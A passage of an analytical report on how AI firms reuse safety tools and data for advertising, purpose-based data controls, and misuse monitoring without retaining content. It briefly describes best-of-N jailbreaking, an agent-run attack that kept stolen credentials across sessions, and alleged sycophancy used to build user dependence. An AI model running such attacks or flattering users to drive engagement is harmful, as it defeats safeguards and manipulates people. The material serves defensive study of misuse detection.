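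Events soon afterwards do not suggest that OpenAI simply gave up safety to keep users. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, although some people were still attached to it. Fortune (2026) put their number at about 100,000 a day, or 0.1% of users. They complained that the newer GPT-5.2 was a poor substitute, partly because its guardrails discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. Losing so few users would do OpenAI little harm, so the decision is weak evidence of what it would do if a safety measure drove away many more.

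### State investigations and lawsuits

In June 2026, a coalition of 42 US state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI, according to Stan (2026) in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. New York subpoenaed documents on advertising, user engagement and user retention, as well as health data and the treatment of minors and older people. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would "engage constructively".

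The subpoena could produce better evidence than any outside test. If OpenAI's records show that it chose a weaker distress threshold to keep users, they would document the feared reuse. Evidence that safety staff set the threshold without seeing figures on return visits would count strongly against it.

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of harmful products. The states also allege that some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion show that the company was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and create dependency. The complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are much weaker evidence than eight independent findings would be.

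These are allegations, and OpenAI has described its aims differently. In 2025 its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company wanted "healthy engagement" and paid attention to whether users returned as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. That is probably a fair inference for most people, but a weaker one for the heaviest users, because OpenAI's own researchers found signs of dependence among them.

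The states may find intent difficult to prove from the GPT-4o update alone. In its published accounts, OpenAI describes misreading its tests, and its quick rollback fits that explanation. The employees' statements about return visits help the states more, because they suggest that OpenAI knew, when it overruled its testers, that the update kept people coming back. That would be evidence about OpenAI's pursuit of engagement, but it would not show that OpenAI had used distress scores to increase it.

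## Age prediction and sensitive-topic detection in chatbot advertising

OpenAI openly uses safety tools to run its advertising business. Before ChatGPT shows an ad, software checks whether the user is probably an adult and whether the conversation is about a sensitive topic. These checks protect users and limit how much advertising space OpenAI can sell.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 31 August it was reporting ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI drops 25,000 user floor for ChatGPT ad exclusion audiences* (2026). An earlier PPC Land article, *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*, puts the company's internal target for 2026 at $2.4 billion.

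### How ChatGPT selects an ad

A help page, OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes the main steps, though not their exact order:

1. The system checks the account. Only people on the Free and Go plans see ads, and OpenAI excludes accounts that it identifies as belonging to someone under 18.
2. It checks the conversation. Ads cannot appear near sensitive topics, such as personal health, mental health and politics.
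3. It looks for ads that suit the current chat. It considers each ad's text and landing page, the audience the advertiser has chosen, and the advertiser's "context hints", which describe the conversations where the product might be relevant.
4. If the user has personalisation switched on, it can also draw on past chats, saved memories and the ads the person has hidden or clicked on.
5. It ranks the remaining ads by a combination of factors, including relevance and how much each advertiser has bid.
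6. It places a labelled ad below ChatGPT's answer.

Bids seem to have become more important since the launch. In its original announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said only that it would show the most relevant ad first.

The model that writes the answers runs separately from the ad system and has no access to the ads unless a user shares one with it. OpenAI also promises not to optimise for time spent, though longer conversations give it more places to put ads.

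### Age prediction

Age prediction estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. It uses the person's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day they are active, their longer-term usage patterns and the general topics they discuss.

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* gives two reasons for the tool. Teenagers would automatically get extra protection from sensitive or harmful content, and OpenAI could "treat adults like adults" by letting them use ChatGPT more freely. The tool was therefore meant from the start to loosen restrictions on adults as well as to protect teenagers.

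Advertising followed within weeks. By 28 January OpenAI had promised not to show ads to under-18s, according to the University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's use of age prediction in advertising is disclosed shared use, because the help page lists the tool as one way of deciding who sees ads. Twitter, by contrast, used security phone numbers for advertising for years before telling anyone.

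OpenAI's European privacy policy lists age estimation among its measures for meeting legal obligations and protecting people, not under advertising. Keeping ads away from children fits that purpose. But the same score also confirms that someone is old enough to see ads, which is closer to a commercial use.

If ChatGPT's age-prediction software misclassifies an adult as a teenager, the account moves to a restricted version called ChatGPT for Teens and stops showing ads. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the person then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age, and verifying successfully removes the restrictions. On a Free or Go account, verification would also make the person eligible for ads again.

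If the software mistakes a teenager for an adult, the teenager sees ads and has little reason to complain. OpenAI will therefore tend to hear when adults are mistaken for teenagers, which costs it advertising revenue, but not when teenagers are mistaken for adults, which adds revenue. Both complaints and revenue give the company a reason to treat users of uncertain age as adults, while lawsuits and age-check laws give it a reason to treat them as teenagers.

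### Sensitive-topic detection

OpenAI was detecting sensitive conversations before it had ads to keep out of them. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (October 2025) describes classifiers that check text, images and audio in real time, and the router that handles sensitive conversations. These tools were meant to block harmful material and give distressed people better answers.

The advertising rules cover a wider range of conversations, which OpenAI's *Ad policies* divides into two groups. "Brand unsafe" conversations include discussions of child abuse and requests for help with hacking. "Sensitive user" conversations include those in which a vulnerable person is using the model. The software checks what the conversation is about, whether the sensitive subject is central to it, and whether the user has disclosed a sensitive personal situation. Ads can still appear when a sensitive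 subject is mentioned only in passing. Calling a conversation fictional or educational does not automatically allow ads.

This is also disclosed shared use, since OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT the basics*, lists both user trust and brand safety as aims of the policy. However, the help page does not state whether the ad system uses the same classifiers as the system that routes distressed people to a safer model. If both systems share classifiers, a change made to recover advertising space could also affect who gets the safer answers, unless OpenAI sets a separate threshold for each.

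Whether ads are kept away from sensitive conversations depends on how OpenAI defines the excluded topics as well as how accurately its software detects them. At launch, OpenAI barred ads near "health, mental health or politics". Its help page now refers to "personal health". This may only clarify the original rule, but it could also allow ads near general health questions, such as how a vaccine works. OpenAI said in the launch announcement that it would "expand responsibly as safeguards mature", so the list of excluded topics may change.

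OpenAI promises on its help page that ads will not appear near sensitive topics, but it does not rule out that a past chat about an illness could affect the ads beside a later chat about holidays. With personalisation on, the system may use "select signals" from past chats, and the page does not explain how OpenAI selects them.

### What the threshold is worth

Suppose people send ChatGPT a billion messages and 2% of them, or 20 million, are about health. If detection catches 95% of these, it misses a million, and ads could appear alongside them. Not all of the missed messages would have an ad, because an advertiser still has to want the space.

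OpenAI could catch more sensitive messages by blocking ads at a lower level of suspicion, but it would also block ads on a larger number of ordinary messages. The error rates below are invented to show the trade-off.

| Setting | Health messages caught | Other messages wrongly blocked | Health messages still open to ads | Other messages closed to ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 90% | 0.2% | 2 million | about 2 million |
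| Middle | 95% | 1% | 1 million | 9.8 million |
| Stricter | 99% | 5% | 200,000 | 49 million |

Moving from the middle setting to the stricter one keeps ads away from another 800,000 health messages, but also blocks them from 39.2 million ordinary messages. The number of messages open to ads falls by about 4%. If revenue fell in proportion, a business earning $1 billion a year would lose about $41 million. The real loss could be much smaller, because advertisers might spend the same money on other conversations.

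A looser setting would help OpenAI and companies that sell products people look for when something is wrong, such as sleeping aids. A stricter one would help people who want to discuss an illness without seeing ads. Some advertisers would also prefer a stricter setting because they don't want their brand next to a distressing conversation.

Advertisers' caution will not protect every user. A company might refuse to advertise beside a chat about suicide but want to advertise beside one about back pain. The chat about back pain is harmless to the brand, but it may still be private to the user.

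There is a good case for using safety tools to limit advertising. Age prediction and topic detection both exclude people or conversations from ads, and OpenAI does not describe using either score to target anyone. Without age prediction, the company would have to trust the birth dates people enter or ask far more of them for proof of age. Topic detection can prevent someone describing a panic attack from being shown an ad for a supplement.

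The arrangement also gives OpenAI a financial interest in where it sets a safety threshold. The University of Sydney article asks whether the company's voluntary safeguards will hold once advertising becomes central to its business. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned as the ad test began. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has loosened either check to earn more, so this kind of reuse is so far feared but not documented.

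OpenAI's published results would not reveal such a change. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. In the example above, the health messages missed at the middle setting make up only 0.1% of all messages, too few to noticeably change an average. A more useful figure would be the share of sensitive conversations that carried an ad, based on a sample that human reviewers checked.

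### 404 Media's test

Advertisers can choose specific people as well as subjects. In *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, Cox (2026) tested the system for the technology site 404 Media in October 2026 by running two ads in ChatGPT. Both ads warned that ChatGPT was not private because OpenAI paid people to read users' chats, and linked to an article about these contractors. In the context hint, Cox asked for people interested in privacy, the privacy of ChatGPT or current technology.

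OpenAI also let Cox create an "audience" from a list of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, which are codes that identify phones to advertisers. Facebook and Twitter offered similar customer-list matching. *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email* (2026), a companion newsletter, makes clear that Cox did not use anyone's personal data. The test therefore showed how easily an outsider can advertise in ChatGPT, but it did not show an ad reaching someone on a list. The evidence for list matching comes from OpenAI's tools and statements.

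An advertiser needs at least 25,000 matched users to aim a campaign at a list. Cox describes 25,000 as the minimum length of the list, but under OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, only entries that match a ChatGPT user count. If 40% of entries matched, the advertiser would need a list of 62,500. The same minimum applies when an advertiser adjusts its bid for people on a list, where it can multiply the bid by anything from 0.1 to 10.

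Smaller lists can only exclude people from a campaign, and until late August 2026 advertisers could not use them at all. Advertisers also cannot get around this limit by including a large list and then excluding almost everyone on it, because OpenAI requires the remaining audience to have at least 25,000 matched users.

OpenAI told 404 Media that advertisers cannot see which users matched or select individuals from an audience. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) quotes the statement at length. OpenAI usually deletes uploaded files within 24 hours. When Cox asked whether it hashes the contact details that advertisers upload in readable form, OpenAI replied only that it accepts both readable and hashed lists.

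In November OpenAI published rules for these lists in its *Ad Tools Terms* (2026). Advertisers must have collected the data themselves, so unlike Twitter's advertisers, they cannot upload a list from a data broker. They also cannot provide data about people's health, political opinions or financial distress, among other things.

Those rules will be hard to enforce from the lists alone. A clinic's patient list looks the same as a shoe shop's customer list when both contain only phone numbers. OpenAI can reject an audience, but to apply the rules it would need to know who the advertiser was and how they had chosen the people on the list.

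### Whether OpenAI matches verification phone numbers

OpenAI's published documents do not make clear whether advertisers can match their lists against phone numbers that people gave only to verify an account. The instructions for custom audiences do not specify which of a user's numbers can be matched, and the terms for advertisers do not mention verification.

OpenAI's *Phone only signups* describes several uses for phone numbers but does not mention advertising. Some people use a number to open an account and reset its password, and developers may have to verify one before they get an API key. OpenAI also limits how many accounts can share a number, which makes it harder for one person to open dozens.

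The European privacy policy allows personalised ads to use account information, which includes contact details, whatever the reason a person supplied them. The policy could therefore cover such a use, but it does not confirm it.

OpenAI already has software that could do the matching. When a user imports contacts from a phone, OpenAI hashes the numbers and keeps checking whether they belong to existing accounts. The company also sends hashed email addresses and phone numbers to social networks and advertising platforms to promote its own products, according to another of its help pages. That page does not exempt verification numbers either. Users can opt out, but the setting was on by default for the two free accounts that WIRED checked, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default*.

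The reuse of verification phone numbers for matching is therefore feared but unconfirmed. OpenAI could settle the question with a statement like the one in Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*, which tells Claude users that their number is "only used for account verification and not for any other purposes".

Outsiders might be able to test OpenAI's practice. In the Facebook audit, researchers added one phone number to a list and checked whether the estimated audience changed. ChatGPT's ad manager labels a list "Exclusion only" if it has fewer than 25,000 matched users. In principle, researchers could build a list with 24,999 matches, add a number that its owner had given only for verification, and see whether the label disappeared. They would need thousands of willing participants, and OpenAI might make the count less precise, as Facebook did. OpenAI's terms also forbid using these tools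 to identify users, so the researchers would probably need its permission.

### Three advertising modes in Europe

OpenAI's European policy of 24 August 2026 sets out three modes for people on its cheaper plans.

| Mode | Data used to choose ads | How a person gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised ads | Account information, chats (including past ones), usage and ad history, device information | By giving consent |
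| Generic ads | The current chat, location, time of day and type of device | By declining personalised ads and keeping the usual limits |
| No ads | None | By accepting additional limits on a free account |

Ads began appearing in 31 European markets on the same day, but without personalisation. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that OpenAI will ask people to opt in before personalised ads begin. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that reports that past chats are off-limits for advertising are correct only for the generic mode.

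Even generic ads depend on what a person is writing. Someone who declines personalisation and then describes a medical problem still relies on topic detection to keep an ad off the screen. A detection failure may even be more noticeable without personalisation, because the system chooses ads mainly from the current chat.

In Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe*, published shortly before the launch, privacy lawyer Clara Westbrook said that people might feel pressured to pay if they did not want OpenAI to use their data for ads. The free mode without ads partly answers this objection, but it has limits, and OpenAI's general help page gives fewer messages and no image generation as examples. People who confide in ChatGPT a great deal have the most to gain from avoiding ads, but they would also run out of messages first.

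### How Meta and other companies differ

In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use what people said to its chatbot, Meta AI, to help personalise the posts and ads they saw on services such as Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chatted about hiking might later see an ad for boots. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

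Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show people ads. Its list is longer than the examples on OpenAI's help page. Meta's promise limits how it chooses ads, wherever they appear, whereas OpenAI promises not to put ads beside sensitive conversations. Having both promises would protect users better than having only one.

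Failing to detect a sensitive topic also has different effects in the two systems. If OpenAI's software doesn't recognise a conversation about depression, an ad may appear in that conversation, where the person can at least see the connection. If Meta's software doesn't recognise it, the conversation could influence the ads the person sees in another app days later, and they would have little chance of tracing those ads back to the chat.

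Among its AI tools, Google was testing ads only in its search engine's AI features in May 2026, according to The Decoder. This limits where the problem can arise but doesn't remove it, because people also type sensitive questions into search engines.

The available evidence on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, concerns tracking. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a study by the Spanish research institute IMDEA, which found that pages containing shared Grok conversations sent TikTok a screenshot. Across the chatbots in the study, 80.8% of outside services remained active after a user rejected cookies. These findings do not show that xAI chooses ads from people's chats, but they do show how tracking can bypass topic detection. A company can keep ads away from a conversation about an illness while a tracker on the same page sends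 out the conversation's title.

Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep ads out of Claude. It still has to decide how cautious its safety classifiers should be, and it could lose subscribers if a filter annoys them. But it would not gain advertising space if a classifier missed a sensitive conversation.

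## Labelling data by purpose and blocking other uses

A company can keep a promise not to use safety data for advertising only if it knows where that data goes. In 2021, privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising and business team warned colleagues that the company did not know where its user data went. According to Motherboard, which obtained their memo the following year, they compared the data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake and asked how anyone could put the ink back. They concluded that Facebook could not confidently make promises such as "we will not use X data for Y purpose", although regulators expected it to. The FTC's order had already barred the company from advertising with older phone numbers that it had collected for security.

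Facebook replied that the memo left out its existing controls and did not show that the company was breaking privacy law. Its representatives accepted that it did not have technical control over every piece of data. But they said that when users opted out of advertising use of their data, a flag recording the opt-out already travelled with the data. That flag is a simple purpose label, and Meta has since built a much larger system on the same idea.

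### Access control and information-flow control

Access control decides who may read a table of data. Information-flow control also decides where the data may go afterwards.

Suppose a social network has a table of abuse reports, labelled for safety use only, and a table of clicks on ads. An advertising analyst wants to know which ads people click after they report harassment. The analyst used to work on the safety team and still has permission to read the abuse reports, so they write a query that joins the two tables by account number.

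If access control is the only safeguard, the analyst can run the query and save the result as a new table with its own list of permitted readers. The rest of the advertising team can then use the table, and nothing in it shows that half the data came from abuse reports.

With information-flow control, software examines the query first. It finds two input tables and one output, then works out what anyone may do with the output:

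purposes allowed for the result = purposes allowed for the first table ∩ purposes allowed for the second

The symbol ∩ means that only purposes on both lists survive.

| Table | Allowed purposes |
|---|---|
| Abuse reports | Safety |
| Ad clicks | Safety, advertising |
| Joined result | Safety |

The software blocks the analyst's job because its purpose, advertising, is not on the list of purposes allowed for the result. A safety team could run the same query to look for scam ads that lead to harassment. The result would carry the safety label, so an advertising job that tried to read it a month later would also fail.

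The analyst might try to avoid the block by using the abuse reports only as a filter, keeping the clicks of people who had filed a report. The output would look like ordinary click data, but everyone in it would have reported abuse. The software therefore has to count any table used as a filter among a job's inputs. It also has to check the real purpose of each job, since an analyst who could declare any purpose could choose "safety".

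### Early systems

In *Hippocratic Databases*, Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues (2002) proposed a database that would store purposes with the data and run only queries that fit the purposes for which a company had collected it. In their example, an online bookseller's shipping program can read a customer's address but not the credit card number. This approach, called purpose-based access control, checks each query against a purpose, but a company also needs to track where the results go.

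Microsoft built a system that did this for its search engine, Bing. Sen, Guha and colleagues describe its two parts in *Bootstrapping Privacy Compliance in Big Data Systems* (2014). Legalease is a language in which privacy staff with little programming experience can write rules. Grok (unrelated to xAI's chatbot) maps how data moves between programs and labels the data.

In the main example, which involves oversight data, Bing's advertising programs must not use a full IP address, but they may use a shortened one. Programs that detect abuse may use the full address if they do not combine it with account information. Legalease expresses this policy as a rule with exceptions, some of which have their own exceptions.

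Writing the rules was easier than labelling the data. Bing's code had no purpose labels, and several thousand developers were changing it. On an average day the system processed 1.1 million different lines of code, about a fifth of which had changed since the day before. Sen and colleagues started by guessing each column's contents from its name, but the guesses were often wrong. For example, the software identified a column called "emailResponseRate" as email addresses when it contained only numbers.

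Grok then copied each label along the paths the data took, and the team asked developers to check the labels that would settle the most cases. Twelve developer teams checked an average of 18 items each. These checks covered only 0.2% of the code modules but brought the share of the data map with accurate data-type labels to 60%.

That small amount of checking achieved a lot, but it left 40% of the map without labels the team could rely on. Sen and colleagues could not measure how many violations Grok missed, because nobody had a complete set of correct labels to compare with. They also warned that Grok gave only weak protection against developers who deliberately mislabelled data. Grok sent possible violations to auditors but did not stop the jobs.

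### How Meta's Policy Zones works

Policy Zones, which Meta (2024) described in an engineering post, can block a job while it is running. Staff annotate a dataset, and rules determine what programs may do with data that carries the annotation.

In a later post, Meta (2025) gives the example of an annotation called MESSAGING_DATA, which covers details such as when a message arrived but not its text. When an engineer submits a query, one program works out which tables it reads and writes. A second compares their annotations with the purpose of the job. If the data flow is acceptable, the second program issues a cryptographically signed token, which the storage system checks before releasing any data. The output table must have the MESSAGING_DATA annotation too. If an engineer forgets to add it, the system either adds it or shows an error.

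Meta does not start blocking as soon as it writes a rule, because that could break working products. It can first run the rule in logging mode, which records violations but lets the jobs continue. Engineers then deal with each violation in one of three ways:

- If the use is allowed, they add the annotation to the destination.
- If it is not allowed, they cut off the flow.
- If the destination does not really receive the protected data, they mark the flow as reclassified, and the annotation stops there.

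They switch on enforcement after resolving the violations. For a complicated rule, this can take hundreds or thousands of engineers.

Without reclassification, labels would spread until they were useless. Suppose a company counts the abuse reports it received on Tuesday. The total reveals nothing about any one person, but it inherits the safety-only label of the table it came from, and so does every chart and budget forecast that uses it. Engineers call this label creep. Meta allows data to be reclassified after certain privacy techniques are applied, such as adding random noise to statistics, or after a human expert reviews it.

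Meta once tried to write rules detailed enough to make such exceptions unnecessary, but its engineers struggled to work out why the system had blocked their jobs. The company switched to simple labels and handled difficult cases through reclassification. It also abandoned other early designs, including a single policy for all privacy rules. In the talk *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones*, Meta engineer Marsala (2025) describes gaps in these designs that forced the company to rebuild parts of the system.

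By July 2025, Policy Zones controlled access to millions of datasets and checked tens of millions of data flows a day. Jha and Aydin (2026), in *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis*, describe a map of Meta's data flows with billions of connections. If these accounts are accurate, Meta has made much progress since the memo. But the figures measure how much work the software does, not how much of Meta's oversight data is correctly labelled or how many flows are exempt.

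### Missing labels, exceptions and broad purposes

A rule cannot protect data that nobody has annotated. Meta (2025) writes that listing and annotating its millions of data assets took several years. The company adds that automatic classifiers helped, but that running them separately from developers' normal work caused problems with accuracy and timing.

Data that a program has transformed is especially hard to follow. One of Meta's tools compares the values that enter a web system with the values that leave it. If a user enters "Buddhist" as their religion and the same word appears in a log, the tool flags with high confidence that the data has moved there. If a program turns a list of two religions into the number 2, nothing matches, and a human reviewer has to decide whether the data has moved. Safety scores have the same problem, because a classifier may turn a message about suicide into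 the number 0.86, which shares no text with the message.

Meta can often trace a transformation by analysing the code instead, but some programs are too flexible for this, so it still keeps their data in separate places. Physical separation is clumsier, but it does not rely on every copy having a label. Leaving logs on a customer's own systems has the same advantage.

Exceptions are another weak point. When a new annotation would break existing jobs, Meta's rollout tool creates a list of suspensions for engineers to clear later. These are meant to keep products working, so they presumably let data flows continue for a time. A team about to launch a product would have little reason to start by clearing the suspension for a flow the product depends on. Reviewers may face similar pressure when someone asks them to reclassify data. There is no public evidence that Meta's staff have misused either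 process, but a count of old suspensions would show whether temporary exceptions were becoming permanent.

A correct label can also allow too many uses. Meta uses details about messages to improve product performance, detect abuse and protect users from harm. If one label, such as "safety and product improvement", covers all three purposes, the software has almost nothing to block. An engineer could study whether warnings about abusive messages make people open the app less often, and call this product improvement. *Data Repurposing through Compatibility* (2023) argues that the way companies typically word their purposes makes it harder to assess reuse properly.

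In 2020, Facebook weakened a demotion because people were visiting less often. Even narrow data labels would not have prevented this, because the harm scores still served a safety purpose and no protected data had to reach an advertising system. Commercial pressure affected the strength of the demotion, which labels do not control. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) proposes recording safety thresholds and release criteria in the same map as the data. An investigator could then see who changed a threshold and when, even if the training data stayed the same.

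### How training removes labels

Information loses its label most easily when it is used to train a model. Training turns labelled rows into weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. No weight belongs to a single row, so nobody can attach a row's label to the part of the model that the row influenced.

Meta labels the whole model. Its software applies the training data's annotations to the training job and then to the finished model, although engineers can override them. According to Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025), a job that uses protected data of this kind can start only if every dataset allows the intended purpose.

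This works well for a spam filter, which has one purpose, but badly for a general chatbot. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on a million conversations, a thousand of which came from safety reviews and are labelled safety-only. Under the strict rule, the whole chatbot becomes safety-only and the company cannot sell it. If a reviewer reclassifies the model, the company can sell it, but the thousand conversations still influence its answers and the label no longer restricts anything. The company can avoid this choice only by removing the thousand conversations before training.

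Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, found the same problem with confidential documents at work. If an employer trains a model on files from every department, someone in sales may be able to get salary policies out of it. Filters on the model's answers cannot reliably prevent this, because they cannot tell which training data an answer came from. The researchers would let a person use a model only if that person is allowed to read every document in its training data.

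If a company applied that rule to all its files, there might be nobody who could use the model. Bhatt and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the users first and training only on documents that all of them may read. Microsoft offers a version of this in Copilot Tuning. A company could do the same with purposes by deciding what a model is for and then leaving out any data whose label forbids that use. The drawback is that the model would learn from less data.

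A label on the model may also fail to carry over to its output. An advertising program can use a distress classifier without having a copy of it, by sending it a message and receiving a score. Meta records which models its programs call and what the models return, so it could extend the label to the score. A model's origins are harder to trace if engineers trained it on another model's answers, a method called distillation, or made it by merging the weights of several models. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* points out that existing standards for recording how software was made assume that each product has one parent, so they cannot represent either process.

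### Research on tracking purpose through models

Some researchers keep restricted information in a separate part of the model. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2023) divides the training data into domains and gives each domain its own component, called an expert. For each request, the system uses only the experts the user may access and chooses among those without using information from the rest, so data in a forbidden domain cannot affect the answer. AdapterSwap, a method summarised in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), uses a small, removable set of extra weights for each level of access.

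A company could adapt these methods by storing what it learns from crisis conversations in a removable component and leaving that component out whenever the model helps select an ad. It would have to plan this before training. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that restricted knowledge is nearly impossible to remove cleanly from a model's shared weights without damaging the model. All of this work deals with what different users may see, so its value for separating safety from advertising is untested.

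*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) presents FG-Trac, an add-on that keeps a verifiable record of individual training examples through each stage of training. In tests that included two medical datasets, it did not make the models' predictions less accurate. FG-Trac could show that a safety-only conversation had been used in training, but someone would still have to decide what to do with the model.

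AI agents create a further problem because they can read a labelled document, rewrite it in their own words and use it in another task. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tests NeuroTaint, a system that tries to detect this. On a benchmark designed for the problem, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the cases in which information had spread, compared with 54% for an earlier system called FIDES. On an older security benchmark, it was only slightly better than FIDES. Most of the cases NeuroTaint missed involved information that the agent had reworded or carried from one session to another. A summary of a user's distress, written in one conversation and used in the next, would involve both.

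### What outsiders can check

Agrawal and colleagues wanted people to be able to verify how a database used their information. Two decades later, even a court had difficulty doing this with Facebook. At a hearing in March 2022, a court-appointed expert asked two Facebook engineers what personal data the company kept in about 55 of its systems. The Intercept (2022) reports that Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, doubted that any single person could answer. He said the company produced few diagrams or documents and that often "the code is its own design document". Meta replied that it was not surprising that one engineer did not know where all the data was, and that it had invested heavily in data controls. Meta has since described a map of its data flows, which should make the expert's question easier to answer.

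Outsiders can sometimes detect the reuse of an identifier, as researchers did with phone numbers in the Facebook audit. Reuse of a safety score is harder to detect. Researchers could write distressed messages from test accounts and compare the ads shown to those accounts and to others. A difference would suggest that the messages had affected the ads, but it would not reveal whether the advertising system had used a safety score or the text itself.

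An auditor with access to the company's systems could learn much more. They could submit a harmless advertising job that tries to read a safety-only table and see whether the software refuses it. They could also examine the list of reclassified flows, which would show where labels had stopped applying. Companies have reasons to resist this kind of inspection. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* lists trade secrets, the risk of legal liability and data licences that forbid disclosure.

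Cryptography may eventually let a company prove some claims about how it trained a model without opening its records. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a company trained a model on the data it declared and under a stated policy. These proofs can establish that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Such a proof would make it harder to add safety-only conversations to a declared training run undetected. It would not help if someone had mislabelled those conversations, or if the company had used them to train another, undeclared model.

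## Monitoring misuse without keeping the content

Purpose labels restrict what a company does with the conversations it holds, so they work only if the company applies them correctly. A company that keeps no readable copy of a conversation has much less to misuse. AI providers have offered some business customers *zero data retention*, under which the provider discards prompts and outputs once it has processed a request. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded that they could not detect some dangerous misuse under this arrangement, and each designed a system to monitor conversations over time without letting its staff read them.

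### Misuse that spans many requests

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes an attack called best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. If each variation independently has a 1% chance of working, 300 attempts give the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success. Software that examines each prompt and then discards it would flag each one as only mildly suspicious and would not link the 300 together.

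Other attacks are harder to recognise because no single prompt looks suspicious. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* includes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security engineer might ask either question, but together they could be preparation for a break-in.

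AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, add to the problem. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against about 50 organisations in which one agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

A provider could catch some best-of-N attacks by counting refused prompts, without storing any text. Houze's example requires keeping more, because the software needs a record of what the first conversation was about. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. The companies' designs differ mainly in who holds that information.

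### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs from its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for 30 days. The rule applied on every platform that offered the models, including those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It changed nothing for people on consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept their chats.

Anthropic said it was keeping the data to support its safety work. By default, its staff cannot read the conversations. They can see one only through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged it. A small group of approved reviewers reads these conversations, and a tamper-proof log records each time they open one. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. The conversations kept longest are therefore likely to include the most sensitive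 ones.

In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and could harm its business, especially if competitors did not follow. It still considered the rule essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests.

According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many businesses understood why the rule existed but found it hard to follow. A bank that lets another company store sensitive data may have to notify its own customers and change its contracts. Some industries also have strict rules about who may see legally privileged documents or drug safety reports, so review by Anthropic's staff was a problem even if the reviewers were trustworthy.

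### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed a different approach called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presents it as a way to find patterns across conversations while preserving zero data retention. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that the Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

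Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by an AI consultancy, summarises OpenAI's technical guide for customers. Combined with OpenAI's announcement, it gives this sequence:

1. A safety classifier refers an interaction for further examination, or the system selects one as part of a sample.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and the response.
3. It writes them to storage that the customer rents from Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner.
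4. OpenAI keeps an index entry showing where the record is, but no copy.
5. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions.
6. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the type of activity and its severity. The customer receives the full alert.

OpenAI can then decide whether to act against the account. Its staff cannot open the conversation, but the customer can share it, for example to appeal. Under "zero" retention, OpenAI therefore keeps nothing readable, but the customer may hold a month of records that it would not otherwise have kept.

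There are important exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and people review them, because US law requires companies to report such material. In its documentation for developers, OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, after notifying them in writing. It can then use one of two other arrangements:

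- *Private Retention* keeps encrypted content on OpenAI's own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise.
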